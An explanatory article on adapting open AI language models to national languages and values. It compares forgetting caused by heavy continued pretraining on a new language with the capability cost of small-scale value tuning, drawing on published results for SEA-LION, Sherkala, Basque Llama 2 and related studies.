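# Forgetting from language adaptation and the cost of value tuning in localized AI models

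## What are language adaptation and value tuning?

Language adaptation and value tuning both change an existing AI language model to suit a particular country. Language adaptation trains the model on a large body of text in a new language, usually billions of words, until it reads and writes that language well. Value tuning uses a far smaller set of example answers to change the positions the model takes on moral, social or political questions. Many national AI projects do some of both, often starting with a model released by a foreign company, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

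Localization projects start from someone else's model because training one from scratch is expensive. Drayson (2026) reports in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* that training the Llama 3.1 family took 39.3 million hours on H100 processors, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *Fanar 2.0* that they had 256 of those chips for the whole second generation of Qatar's national AI platform, so training the Llama 3.1 family would have taken them more than seventeen years. But Meta publishes the models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine their output, and anyone who has the weights can continue training the models. The model a project begins with is its starting model, and the result is a localized model.

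A full project runs through continued pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning.

### Continued pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the token that really does come next gets a higher probability, and continued pretraining is more of the same on new text. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

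$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here θ is the model's weights, y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is all the tokens before it, and P_θ is the probability the model assigns. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is near 0, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. The minus sign makes that number positive, so the loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Nobody has to label the text. The formula has no separate terms for grammar, facts or opinions, and the model learns whatever regularities help it predict the next token.

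A model for Kazakh shows the usual scale. In *Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat*, Koto, Joshi and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on 45.3 billion tokens, in 11,433 steps of about 4 million tokens each. They first had to change the vocabulary, because Llama's original tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, split the average Kazakh word into 4.73 pieces. They added about 31,500 new tokens, which reduced the average to 2.04, and set each new token's initial embedding to an average of those of the five most similar old tokens.

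Of the 45.3 billion tokens, 19.45 billion are Kazakh, 19.45 billion are English, and 6.4 billion are Russian and Turkish combined. The English is there partly because good Kazakh text is scarce and skills carry over between languages. It also serves as replay, which is text like the original training data, mixed in so that the model keeps its old abilities. Meta has not disclosed exactly what Llama's training data contained, so Koto and colleagues ran small experiments to find out which English sources worked as replay. When they cut the share of English, English performance fell and Kazakh gained little.

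### Supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is different from answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with the answers it should give. The loss is the one above, except that the sum runs only over the answer's tokens, with the prompt as context.

This step can be large. Koto and colleagues trained on about 7.5 million pairs, going through them three times, and most of the Kazakh pairs were machine translations of English sets. The part closest to value tuning is a set of roughly 100,000 safety pairs. Five expert annotators wrote the first safety prompts, some of them about situations specific to Kazakhstan, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied Kazakhstan-specific replies. Such data mostly teach a model when to refuse or be careful, and only incidentally which views to express on marriage or religion.

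Datasets that target values directly are much smaller. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, wrote 594 short descriptions of the ten basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which include tradition, security and achievement. They put each description into several differently worded survey questions, producing 16,000 examples. Each example asks the model to rate from 1 to 6 how much a statement motivates it, and the correct answer is a single digit. That digit is always 1 for the value being weakened. For the other nine, it is the answer the original model gave most often, which keeps those values in place. The experiment tested a method and was not aimed at any particular country, but it gives a fair idea of how little data value tuning can use.

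Jupiter-N, Drayson's adaptation of Nvidia's 120-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Super for the United Kingdom, also used little data for value tuning. Its dataset for British "cultural alignment" has 1,410 examples and 1.4 million tokens, about 0.2% of the training mix. Sherkala's Kazakh text alone is nearly 14,000 times as large.

### Preference tuning

Sherkala's training ends with fine-tuning. Other projects then train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to shift it towards the preferred one. Abbas and colleagues used 280,000 such pairs for Fanar. To build the cultural pairs, they collected answers that users had flagged as bad, sorted them by theme, and generated a culturally fitting answer and a deliberately unfitting one for each theme, with the unfitting one used as the rejected answer.

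A common method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d(y_w) - d(y_l))\big)\big]$$

where, for any answer y,

$$d(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer (the winner), and y_l is the rejected one (the loser). d(y) is positive if training has made the answer y more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole answer, and π_ref is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy normally made just before this step. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, 𝔼 is the average over all pairs, and β is a positive number that the developers choose.

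Before the first update the two models are identical, so d is 0 for both answers, σ gives one half and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.63 with β at 0.1. The loss depends only on how the answers' probabilities change relative to the reference model, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in each update. A pair whose two answers take the same side on, say, immigration therefore carries almost no information about which side to take.

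The reference model also limits how far the new model moves during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from an older objective, which is to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the reference. KL divergence measures how far one set of predictions has moved from another, and a larger β penalizes that movement more. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues built models for Southeast Asian languages using SimPO, a variant that has no reference model.

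| Project | Starting model | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherkala | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.3 billion tokens | about 7.5 million pairs | none | Koto and colleagues |
| SEA-LION v3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 200 billion tokens | 16.8 million pairs | one round of SimPO | Ng and colleagues |
| Fanar 2.0 | Gemma 3 27B | about 120 billion tokens | about 4 million examples | 280,000 pairs | Abbas and colleagues |
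| Jupiter-N | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | none | about 116,000 examples | none | Drayson |

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers can let training change every weight in the model, which is full fine-tuning, or only a small added set. The standard way to do the latter is low-rank adaptation, LoRA for short, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021). Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

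$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original, and training changes only those. The rank, here 16, limits how complicated the change can be. Hu and colleagues reduced the trainable share to 0.01% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the starting model, and subtracting BA afterwards restores that model.

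Nie and colleagues used LoRA, as did Drayson, while Ng and colleagues did their supervised fine-tuning on all the weights. A model trained with LoRA can still forget, even though its original weights are frozen. The output of each adapted layer is the old output plus whatever BA adds, and the addition can change any answer the model gives, including answers on subjects that the new data never covered.

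### Forgetting and the alignment tax

Forgetting, often called "catastrophic forgetting", is the loss of abilities or knowledge after further training. Researchers have studied it in neural networks since 1989. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting in language models, still defines it in nearly the original way, as the degradation of previously acquired knowledge while a network trains on new data. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count an item as forgotten if the model got it right before a training stage and wrong after, but they note that the knowledge may not be erased, only harder to bring out. For instance, a model specialized for programming may reply to a question about a US president with text that contains the answer but runs on into computer code.

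The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers tune it to behave as they want. The idea appears in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) as a worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) equates the tax with forgetting. That is reasonable for preference tuning such as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the older method that DPO simplifies, but a model can also lose capability without forgetting anything. In one of the 2021 experiments, smaller models wrote worse Python code when given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, although their weights had not changed.

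### Values and knowledge of a culture

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, define a model's values as the stances it takes on questions that call for judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than factual ones like "What is the current immigration rate?" These stances can be measured without settling whether a model has values in the sense that a person does. The researchers asked a model 50 questions on each of 11 topics, drew five answers to every question, and had GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. If the averages for immigration were 0.6 for support, 0.1 for oppose and 0.3 for neutral, those three numbers would be the model's value on immigration. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

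Knowing a culture is different from holding its values, and national projects often mean knowledge when they speak of making a model local. *Typhoon-S* (2026), a report on a Thai model, defines "sovereign capability" by tasks such as local legal reasoning and cultural knowledge. A model could do all of these tasks perfectly and still agree with Californians on every contested question. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a misconception that half the population believes. A model should be aware of the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception half the time. Some data involve both knowledge and values. Jupiter-N's British examples are largely advice on customs, which requires knowing the norms and also recommends following them.

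### The claim

Localized models often show only shallow value change. Either the new values appear in some answers, typically replies to survey questions, but not in the model's other behaviour, or later training easily undoes them. A common explanation is that heavy localization reduces capability, so developers limit it and national values stay shallow.

There is good support for the view that giving a model deep national values would take more training than it could undergo and remain competent. Koto and colleagues warn that text unlike a model's original training data can cause significant forgetting, and developers clearly act on that concern. Abbas and colleagues deliberately kept Fanar's learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, low to avoid it. Ng and colleagues kept a quarter of their training text in English and later blended the original Llama's weights back into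 their model. Sherkala's developers were less cautious with the learning rate, which peaked at 150 times Fanar's. These precautions keep the localized model close to the starting model in all respects, so they may well preserve its views about divorce along with its arithmetic. The order of training matters too. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, describes every round of post-training as a risk to what earlier rounds established, so a final stage meant to repair capability could weaken values instilled earlier.

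But most of the evidence that training reduces capability comes from language adaptation, while the conclusion is about values. The inference that needs testing is that, because heavy training on local text reduces capability, capability loss is what keeps value change shallow. This holds only if lasting value change requires similarly heavy training, or if value tuning on a few thousand examples also seriously reduces capability.

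## Why are the two costs counted as one, and how can they be measured separately?

The confusion between the two losses is mostly implicit, since hardly anyone argues outright that tuning a model's values reduces its capability as much as teaching it a language does. Researchers use the same words for both losses, national projects run both kinds of training in one pipeline, and policy papers tend to present localization as a single choice with a single loss of capability. This makes it easy to apply a figure from one kind of training to the other.

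### The same words for both losses

Lin and colleagues equated the alignment tax with forgetting in 2023, and others have kept the link. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, attribute a substantial part of the tax to the kind of interference that causes catastrophic forgetting. They define the tax as a single subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

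Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the pretrained model, and θ_safe is the same model after safety training, which may be supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both. The formula doesn't separate the effects of different kinds of training between θ_pre and θ_safe. If the model had also been trained on 19 billion tokens of Kazakh, the subtraction would count the damage from that training as alignment tax.

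The two costs share a vocabulary because both can arise from the same mechanism. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss on the new data. Part of that movement may raise the loss on something else, such as general reasoning. This interference can happen whether the new data are Kazakh newspapers or examples of polite refusals. Sun and colleagues estimate the harmful part from small samples of general data and remove it from every safety update. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this increased the average gain across their safety and general tests from 33.98% to 42.74%, so interference probably explains some of the tax. They also list causes other than interference, including poor data, badly calibrated refusals and tests that react to small changes in the model.

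But losses that share a mechanism can differ in size. Harmon and colleagues list earlier research on catastrophic forgetting in one table, covering continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and Lin's work on the alignment tax. The losses they quote on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, range from about 2% for fine-tuning combined with DPO to about 10% for fine-tuning on a succession of tasks. Someone who treats "forgetting" as one quantity could apply either figure to a value-tuned model.

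### Many stages in one pipeline

A project that published only its first and last scores would leave readers unable to say what any one step had cost. SEA-LION's pipeline shows how much such a comparison could hide. The Llama version went through seven stages, three of them merges, in which the developers blended the weights of several models. Ng and colleagues did publish scores for every stage:

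| Checkpoint | Southeast Asian average | English average | English instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 41.48 | 27.88 | 77.03 |
| After continued pretraining | 41.42 | 16.61 | 16.56 |
| After fine-tuning, mostly in English | 50.76 | 24.51 | 62.89 |
| After multilingual fine-tuning | 59.49 | 27.75 | 78.78 |
| After first merge | 59.36 | 27.49 | 76.16 |
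| After second merge | 58.01 | 29.96 | 82.61 |
| After preference tuning | 51.30 | 30.58 | 75.76 |
| After final merge | 61.84 | 30.39 | 80.35 |

The English average fell more than 11 points below its starting value after continued pretraining, but finished 2.5 points above it. Comparing only the first and last rows of the table therefore misses the drop. Almost 90% of it came from the instruction-following test, one of six English tests.

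The choice of baseline makes this drop easy to miss. Ng and colleagues compare their language-trained model with the base version of Llama 3.1, which is not tuned to follow instructions. The base version averages 13.9 in English, so language training appears to have helped. But they started from the instruction-tuned version, which averages 27.88. The true loss may be smaller than 11 points, because the before and after scores come from separate tables, one for chat models and one for base models, and the prompts may differ. Still, Ng and colleagues say that continued pretraining eroded the model's ability to follow instructions.

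The preference-tuning row can be misread in a different way. The 6.7-point fall in the Southeast Asian average at that stage can be mistaken for a large alignment tax because the average leaves out the conversation tests, which improved in all three languages that have them. In Indonesian, the conversation score rose from 56.38 to 68.20, while the score on Tamil language tasks fell from 35.40 to 26.40. Ng and colleagues were tuning for longer, more helpful and more sensitive answers, and they accepted some losses elsewhere, which the final merge largely reversed. None of SEA-LION's stages does value tuning alone, so we can't tell even from this unusually full record how much value tuning alone lowers scores.

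### Localization as one choice

Policy papers simplify for good reasons, but this can mislead readers on this point. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the options for governments that want a language model. Several of them worked on SEA-LION or on Apertus, Switzerland's public model. One option, "tuning based on open-source models", includes continued pretraining, LoRA, instruction tuning and safety tuning. They write that a government taking this option can inherit a global model's general capabilities while adding local knowledge, norms and constraints.

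In Lu and colleagues' paper, too, "cost" means something else, namely chips, salaries, electricity and failed experiments. They report, for example, that the 70-billion-weight version of SEA-LION took 63,360 hours on H100 chips and another 12,800 on the newer H200. The paper treats language and cultural fit as separate aims, but a minister reading it would not learn that one may take thousands of times as much training text as the other.

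The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, groups the methods similarly in its study of Southeast Asian language models. Its glossary defines fine-tuning as adapting a base model to a specific goal, which can involve languages, domains, alignment or instructions. Carnegie reports that most developers in the region choose fine-tuning over training from scratch because it is cheaper and more convenient. It also argues that foreign notions of history absorbed in pretraining will be very difficult to undo later. That may well be true, but it concerns how firmly a model retains what it first learned, and doesn't show that trying to change those notions would make the model less capable.

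A single line for "localization" may be adequate in a budget. Combining the two costs becomes a problem when a government hears that adapting a model damages it and concludes that it should do less value tuning.

### Testing a checkpoint after every stage

A team can measure the two losses separately by saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every stage and giving each copy the same test. In an invented example, a starting model scores 68 on a test of general knowledge, 60 after language training, and 59.5 after value tuning. The total loss is 8.5 points, of which language training accounts for 8, or 94%, and value tuning for half a point. A team that knew only the total might halve its value-tuning data to protect the model. If the loss from value tuning is proportional to the amount of data, that would save a quarter of a point.

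Half a point is hard to measure, though. On a test of 1,000 questions, it is five answers. If one answer in ten changes between the two checkpoints, in either direction, the standard error of the difference is about one point, twice the size of the effect. Reducing that error to 0.16 points takes about 40,000 questions. The prompts and the scoring must also stay the same, since scoring errors can look like lost capability.

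The half point also depends on the order of training. In the example, value tuning came after language training had already altered the model, and its cost might have been higher or lower if it had been applied directly to the starting model. To find out, the team needs one more model that goes through value tuning without language training. The team can then compare the cost of value tuning in the two cases.

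A stage can even have a negative cost, meaning that the score rises, because training sometimes restores answers that a model still knew but had stopped giving. SEA-LION's score for following English instructions rose from 16.56 to 62.89 after a round of fine-tuning, although the starting model already had that skill. Value tuning could do something similar on a small scale, because its examples also show the model what a proper answer looks like. If it destroyed knowledge worth 2 points and restored well-formed answers worth 3, the score would rise by 1 point and hide the loss.

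### Counting the questions gained and lost

A total score cannot reveal a loss of this kind, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Harmon and colleagues therefore follow each question separately. As they point out, learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They give the same N questions to the model before and after a stage and count the answers that changed:

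$$F = \frac{\text{right before, wrong after}}{N} \qquad BT = \frac{\text{wrong before, right after}}{N}$$

F stands for forgetting, and BT stands for backward transfer, which here means answers gained. The change in the total score is BT minus F, so a model that forgets the answers to 10% of the questions and gains the answers to another 10% has the same score as before.

Changes in score can be added across stages, but forgetting can't. Suppose the invented project uses a test of 1,000 questions. Language training loses 110 right answers and gains 30, which takes the model from 680 right answers to 600. Value tuning then loses 45 and gains 40, leaving 595. Forgetting is 11% of the test's questions in the first stage and 4.5% in the second. Suppose also that 35 of the 40 answers gained in value tuning were ones that language training had lost, and that 10 of the 45 answers lost were ones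 the model had gained only during language training. Then 110 of the original 680 right answers are missing at the end, so forgetting over the whole project is 11% of the test's questions, compared with the 15.5% found by adding the two stages.

Multiple-choice tests add a complication, because a model can guess right before training and wrong after it without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. With four options, random picking produces one lucky hit for every three misses, so the share of lucky hits is a third of the share of wrong answers. They estimate how often a lucky hit turns into a miss, and subtract that:

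$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}\big) \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max\big(F - F_{\text{chance}},\ 0\big)$$

The terms ā_pre and ā_post are the shares of right answers before and after training. If a model falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test and no answer changes from wrong to right, F is 10%. Before training it got 20% wrong, which implies that it guessed another 6.7% correctly. Multiplying that 6.7% by the 30% it gets wrong after training gives 2%, and subtracting this from F gives a corrected forgetting of 8%. Harmon and colleagues use the same scores as an example and report about 6% in both the first version of October 2025 and the 2026 conference paper, but their formula gives 8%.

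Even 8% may be too high, because the formula applies the average error rate after training, 30%, to all the lucky hits. A model that still doesn't know the answer to a four-option question will guess wrong 75% of the time. With that figure, the correction and the remaining forgetting would each be 5%. Small amounts of measured forgetting may therefore partly reflect guessing. As a check, Harmon and colleagues also made a stricter count, based on questions where repeated runs of the same model agree, and found the same overall trends.

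The amount of forgetting measured also depends on the prompt. Models specialized for programming appeared to have forgotten a great deal when the researchers gave them a plain chat-style prompt. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few solved examples to show the format, so the researchers used such examples for all base models.

### Forgetting at each stage of training

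Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, with questions from nearly 100 sub-tests. They call forgetting below 10% low, from 10% to 20% moderate, and anything higher high. These are some of the corrected results, as shares of all questions:

| Training | Model before training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
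| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 10.9% | 9.3% |
| Reasoning, small dataset (s1.1) | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning, small dataset (LIMO v1) | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, large dataset of code | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 17.7% | 6.7% |
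| Reasoning, large dataset of mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Continued pretraining caused low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier studies had suggested, and brought few gains outside the subject of its training data. Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on general requests, caused about as much forgetting but brought more gains, especially in mathematics. Forgetting tended to be slightly lower in larger models.

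Two rows of the table cover consecutive training stages of the same model. Qwen2.5 7B first went through continued pretraining on code, which produced Qwen2.5 Coder, and then through instruction tuning. The model forgot more answers in the second stage (10.9%) than in the first (7.6%), which suggests that the stage with the most text doesn't always cause the most forgetting. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, which included solved examples for base models but not for instruction-tuned models.

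The average also obscures large changes in opposite directions within that second stage. After correction for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer fell only from 57.6% to 54.9% overall, but it rose from 40.8% to 61.2% in mathematics and fell from 60.8% to 37.8% in the category labelled "culture". That category consists of two tests, one on understanding sports and the other on recommending films, so it doesn't measure whether a model keeps its knowledge of a country's customs.

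The runs on small datasets come closest to value tuning in scale, though they taught mathematical reasoning. The models forgot between 2.6% and 7.7% and gained more than they lost. Their weights also barely changed. For s1.1, the total change was 0.6% of the size of the original weights, compared with 87% for continued pretraining on code. With large datasets, the amount of data was a poor predictor of forgetting. Narrow data, such as code or mathematics alone, did more harm than a mixture of subjects, and there was no clear difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. KL divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions have moved, may predict forgetting better than the number of examples does.

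Merging had mixed results. When Harmon and colleagues merged Qwen2.5 Coder with its own base model, the result was worse than either. Another merged model got stuck repeating words and phrases. Merging helped slightly in a case where training had changed the weights by only 1.8%. SEA-LION's final merge did far better, recovering 10.5 points on the Southeast Asian average, although Ng and colleagues chose which models to merge partly by their performance. Because a merge can repair a loss or cause one, it needs its own checkpoint, like any other stage.

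These results do not show how much either kind of localization reduces a model's abilities. The continued pretraining was on code and mathematics, and training on a new language may have different effects, particularly if the language has its own script and needs thousands of new tokens. Instruction tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond to requests, and tuning on a dataset about marriage or immigration could have quite different effects.

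## How much does a model forget when it is trained heavily on a new language?

A model trained heavily on a new language can lose anything from none to more than half of its score on a test it used to do well on. The amount depends on which model the developers start from, what they mix into the new text and what training they do afterwards. The loss can also affect the new language. In one experiment with Basque, training damaged an ability the model needed to use its Basque.

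### Basque with and without English

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, started from Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model whose original training data contained less than 0.005% Basque. They continued its pretraining on about 4.7 billion tokens of Basque text, training one version on Basque alone and another on a mix that was 20% English. They trained both versions for 10,000 steps and updated all the weights.

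They first compared the versions' perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

T is the number of tokens in the test text. A model that always split its probability equally among four tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 4, and one that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

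| Version of Llama 2 7B | Basque perplexity | Basque tests (%) | Pattern test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 |
| Basque, with English in the first 1,000 steps | 3.08 | 35.12 | 42.94 |
| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.03 | 39.61 |

The model became about equally good at predicting Basque text, which is what training optimizes, whether or not its training data included English. But the version trained only on Basque scored 28.89% on four sets of Basque multiple-choice questions, just above the roughly 25.6% expected from random guessing.

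A possible explanation comes from the pattern test, which measures in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from a few examples in the prompt. A typical prompt contains lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by a new list, and the model has to infer that it should give the largest number. This requires no knowledge of Basque or English. The Basque-only version's score fell almost to zero in the first few steps, then slowly recovered to about 20%. Most of the Basque tests also begin with five solved examples, so a model that can't infer the pattern from them will do badly even when it has learned the relevant facts.

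The Basque-only version's weights also moved early. After 100 steps, they were seven times as far from the original weights as those of the version also trained on English, and after 1,000 steps they were fifteen times as far. They moved further in the first ten steps than the other version's did in all of training. The two versions' Basque test scores diverged only around step 3,000, long after the damage had occurred.

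Elhady and colleagues concluded that the abrupt change of language causes most of the harm. They tested this by including English in only the first 1,000 steps, and the resulting model did as well as the one trained with English throughout. This is better evidence than the movement of the weights, because the researchers changed one thing and the damage disappeared. It also means that replay can work by easing the transition, even if English is not included throughout training.

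Two methods of limiting how much the weights changed didn't work. With LoRA, the model kept most of its in-context learning but gained almost nothing on the Basque tests. A learning rate ten times lower left the Basque score unchanged, and the pattern score still fell to 29.43%. Elhady and colleagues got good results without English by averaging the weights after each step with those from the step before, giving the older weights 92% of the total. This is puzzling, because the formula they print shrinks every step to 8% of its size, which is the same as lowering the learning rate, and that hadn't worked. Their description may leave something out, so this remedy is less certain than including English.

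The effect of including English in the training mix also varied a lot between models. It raised scores on the Basque tests by 7.3 points for Llama 2 13B and 3.4 for Google's Gemma 2 9B, but only 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The newer models already predicted Basque fairly well, so the change of language was less abrupt for them. Including English didn't always prevent losses. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with the same 20% of English, its pattern score still fell from 44.67% to 32.60% for Arabic and 30.79% for Indonesian.

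### Losses in English and how to shield against them

Basque scores don't measure what happened to the model's English. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) measured how training on Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo affected a model's English. They started from the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, an open model already tuned for conversation, and trained a separate copy for each language on 200 million tokens. That is only about 1% of the Kazakh text Koto and colleagues used for Sherkala, but it contained no English replay.

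When training could change all the weights, scores on eight English tests fell by an average of 20.3% for the 7B model and 22.3% for the 13B model, relative to their original values. The 7B model's scores on the four tests of conversation, instruction following and mathematics fell by 34.1% on average, while its scores on the other four, which covered safety, summarizing, reading and general knowledge, fell by about 6.4%. For example, its win rate against an older GPT-4 in a test of chat quality dropped from 32.6% to 10.4%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped only from 61.8% to 58.0%.

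So most of the loss was in how the model responds to requests. That makes sense, since raw web text contains few instructions followed by good answers. SEA-LION's instruction-following score also collapsed at the same stage. Some of the loss comes from answering in the wrong language. For example, one model trained on Igbo with a rival method of limiting forgetting answered an English question about caring for a wooden table in a mixture of English and Igbo, though its advice about soft cloths and mild detergent was sensible.

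Yamaguchi and colleagues' own method, Source-Shielded Updates, reduced the average loss to 3.4% for the 7B models and 2.8% for the 13B models. It freezes the weights that matter most for English before training begins. To find them, the researchers run 500 English examples through the model and record how strongly each part responds. In a weight matrix, the weight θ_ij multiplies input j and adds the result to output i. Its importance is

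$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where ‖X_j‖₂ is the overall size of input j across the examples, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squares. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 2 scores 1, while a weight of 2 on an input of size 0.1 scores only 0.2. A large weight is therefore unimportant if English text rarely activates its input.

The researchers then add up the scores in each column of the matrix. A column holds all the weights that one input feeds into. They freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals and train the rest on the new language. In a trial with Igbo, the model scored 67.0% on following English instructions when they froze whole columns, compared with 45.7% when they froze individual weights. The 7B models lost 18.2% on the conversation, instruction and mathematics tests when the researchers froze a random half of the columns, compared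 with 5.9% when they chose the columns by importance.

Shielding did little to hinder learning of the new languages. The 7B models' reading comprehension in those languages rose from 33.4% to 40.3% with shielding, and to 39.3% when every weight could change. A variant of LoRA protected English fairly well but did not improve translation into the new languages, much like LoRA in the Basque experiment. Because Yamaguchi and colleagues used so little text, it is still unknown whether training half of a model's weights is enough to learn from tens of billions of tokens. But they did show that a model can learn as much of a new language as it would from full fine-tuning while forgetting about a sixth as much.

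### Where the damage occurs

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's input embedding. It then passes these numbers through a stack of layers and compares the result with an output embedding for every token in its vocabulary. Training can damage any of these parts, and researchers disagree about which part matters most.

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) attributes the damage mainly to the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. For example, the token "harvest" might never appear in the Korean text used to train a model.

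1. At each position, the layers produce a vector h that represents the text so far. The model scores every token t by multiplying h with the token's output embedding w_t, and turns the scores into probabilities p_t.
2. The gradient of the loss L, which gives the direction that would increase the loss, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y])\,h$$

where 𝟏[t = y] is 1 for the token y that really comes next and 0 for all others.

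3. Training moves each embedding against its gradient. This pulls the embedding of the correct token towards h and pushes every other embedding away from h, in proportion to its probability.
4. "Harvest" is never the correct token, so training only ever pushes it away. Each push is tiny, because the model gives "harvest" almost no chance in a Korean sentence, but the pushes all go in much the same direction.
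5. Adam, the usual algorithm for updating weights, then magnifies them. Leaving aside a small term that shrinks all weights, it changes each weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of recent gradients, √v̂ is their typical size, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. The fraction is about 0.91 if a gradient is steadily 10⁻⁷, and about 1 if it is steadily 10⁻⁴, a thousand times as large. Adam therefore moves the embedding of "harvest" almost as fast as the weights that are learning Korean, and the model becomes less and less likely to produce the word, even in English.

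Han and colleagues trained six small models on 40 million tokens of Korean, freezing one group of weights at a time. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. In five of the six models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed between 31% and 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing an equal number of weights in the layers removed at most 12%. The sixth and smallest model broke down altogether at its learning rate.

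The proposed remedy is to raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ then moves a weight by a thousandth of the learning rate instead of nine tenths. This change removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion weights. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it removed 69.5% in a separate run, replay with 1% of old text removed 27.7%, and the two together removed 79.8%.

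This mechanism also lets developers roughly forecast the forgetting by counting how much of the old text consists of tokens that are rare in the new text. For a model with 410 million weights, the share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. The loss on other text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. An increase of 0.66 nearly doubles the perplexity. When Han and colleagues trained models on English instructions, which contain hardly any unfamiliar vocabulary, the output embeddings mattered much less, and most of the forgetting they could locate was inside the layers.

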